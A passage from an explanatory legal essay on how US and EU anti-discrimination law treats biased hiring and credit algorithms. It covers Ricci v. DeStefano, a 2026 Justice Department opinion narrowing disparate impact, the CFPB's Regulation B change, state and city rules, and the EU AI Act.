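An employer that tries to fix a gap in outcomes between groups can be sued by the people who lose out from the fix. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven gave firefighters an exam for promotion, and white candidates did better than the others. The city feared a disparate impact claim and threw out the results. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had earned promotion. An employer can take such a step only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and New Haven didn't have one.

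Kroll and colleagues read *Ricci* as a reason to build fairness into a model before anyone uses it, since correcting it after seeing the results might be illegal. Pauline Kim thinks this reads too much into the case. The firefighters in *Ricci* had studied for an exam, and the city threw out the results after learning who had passed. An employer that revises a model for future applicants takes nothing away from anyone already selected. Her distinction seems sound, and the Court said employers may consider how to make a test fair to all races before giving it. But the Court has not decided a case about a revised algorithm.

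The kind of revision also matters. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, by race or sex. This may rule out the separate cut-offs that Kleinberg and colleagues suggested, at least in hiring. Dropping the district variable because it reflects managers' favouritism and does not predict performance is much safer, since the employer has a reason unrelated to anyone's race. Training 100 models and picking the one with the smallest racial gap falls between the two, because everyone faces the same rule but the employer chose it partly for its racial effect. Kim and Eisler acknowledge that courts are becoming less tolerant of redesigns that take protected groups into account.

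### The Justice Department's narrower reading

The Justice Department's opinion of 9 June 2026 uses this difficulty to argue against the doctrine. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear a lawsuit will make decisions by race to keep their numbers even. It reasons that because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the government also may not pressure employers into doing so. The Office concludes that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way of detecting practices that are likely to be intentional discrimination.

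It therefore reads each of the three steps in employers' favour.

| Step | Under the 1978 federal guidelines and the statute | In the Justice Department's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | The plaintiff identifies a practice that causes the gap | The same, with specific supporting facts from the start of the case |
| Justification | The employer shows that the practice is job-related, usually with a validation study | The practice need only be a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose; tests and background checks are presumed job-related |
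| Alternative | The plaintiff shows an equally effective practice with less impact | The same, but the plaintiff loses if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable |

A validation study tests whether a selection method predicts performance. The Office objects that the guidelines require 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation for each study, depending on its type, and that few employers can comply.

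The change to the second step matters most for learned models. Under the guidelines, the company that selected by district would need evidence that district predicts good work. Under the Justice Department's reading, it might only have to say that people who live nearby are less likely to quit, a plausible claim, since Evolv found that distance from work predicted quitting. Under that reading, the burden that Kim and Eisler expect to fall on companies with unexplained models would mostly disappear.

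The worry about quotas is serious, and the Supreme Court has expressed it too. The opinion's reading of what Congress enacted is less persuasive. The lower courts in *Griggs* had found no intention to discriminate, and Duke Power still lost. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intent, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect, but the Supreme Court did not base its decision on that risk. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute and required employers to prove "business necessity", which is hard to read as meaning only "reasonable".

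Courts don't have to follow the opinion, and a later administration can withdraw it. Employers can still lose disparate impact cases, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The opinion's immediate effect is on government enforcement. The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in his case but has since decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green reports. Private plaintiffs will have to bring more of these cases themselves. The opinion doesn't address age discrimination, which a separate statute covers, so it offers Workday little help against the 15,000 people in the age claim.

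### Credit

Federal credit law has changed more sharply. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had included an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes the test, effective 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, objects that the change contradicts 50 years of practice by Congress, courts and regulators.

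This removes the most obvious federal claim against Bank B. Its model approves the minority less often, but that can happen without anyone at the bank intending it. Under the new rule, a rejected applicant would have to show that someone at the bank used district because of its link to race. State law may still offer a claim. For mortgages, the Fair Housing Act may too, since the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact.

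### State and city rules

Illinois has the most direct American rule about a proxy. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using ZIP codes "as a proxy for protected classes". The ZIP code clause doesn't define "proxy". If an employer used ZIP codes to estimate commuting time, a court would have to decide whether the clause forbids this only when the employer meant to sort people by race, or whenever ZIP codes are useful partly because of their link to race. A model can also recover much of the same information from schools or previous employers. The ban on discriminatory effects is broader and probably more important.

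Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools each year, to publish a summary of the results and to notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply. It also does not require tests for age or disability, which are central to the Workday case.

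Few employers seem to have published anything. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the city has done little to look for violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

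Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. As enacted, it required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, including those about jobs, loans and housing, and it covered unlawful impact as well as unlawful treatment. Organisations that used such systems had to assess them every year. Using a system to test for bias, or to widen a pool of applicants, did not count as discrimination, which would have reduced the legal risk of auditing. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while businesses pressed for changes, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to what companies must do now.

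### The EU AI Act

Most of the American rules deal with a system's effects, while the EU's AI Act also regulates how developers build it. The Act classes systems for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, check the training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce those biases. They must also state what they assume the data measure. That requirement could have helped with the hospital software if it had led someone to question whether cost measures illness.

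The Act partly solves the problem of missing data on race. EU privacy law normally restricts the use of sensitive information, such as ethnic origin and health data. The Act lets developers of high-risk systems use this information when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data wouldn't do, but they must delete it afterwards. Sex and age don't count as sensitive information under that law, so developers can test for bias by sex or age more easily.

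These duties apply mostly before a system goes into use. Kim and Eisler point out that the Act doesn't require regular reports of outcomes by group, so a rejected applicant may have no way to learn how a system treats people like them. The Act originally set the duties on high-risk systems to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.
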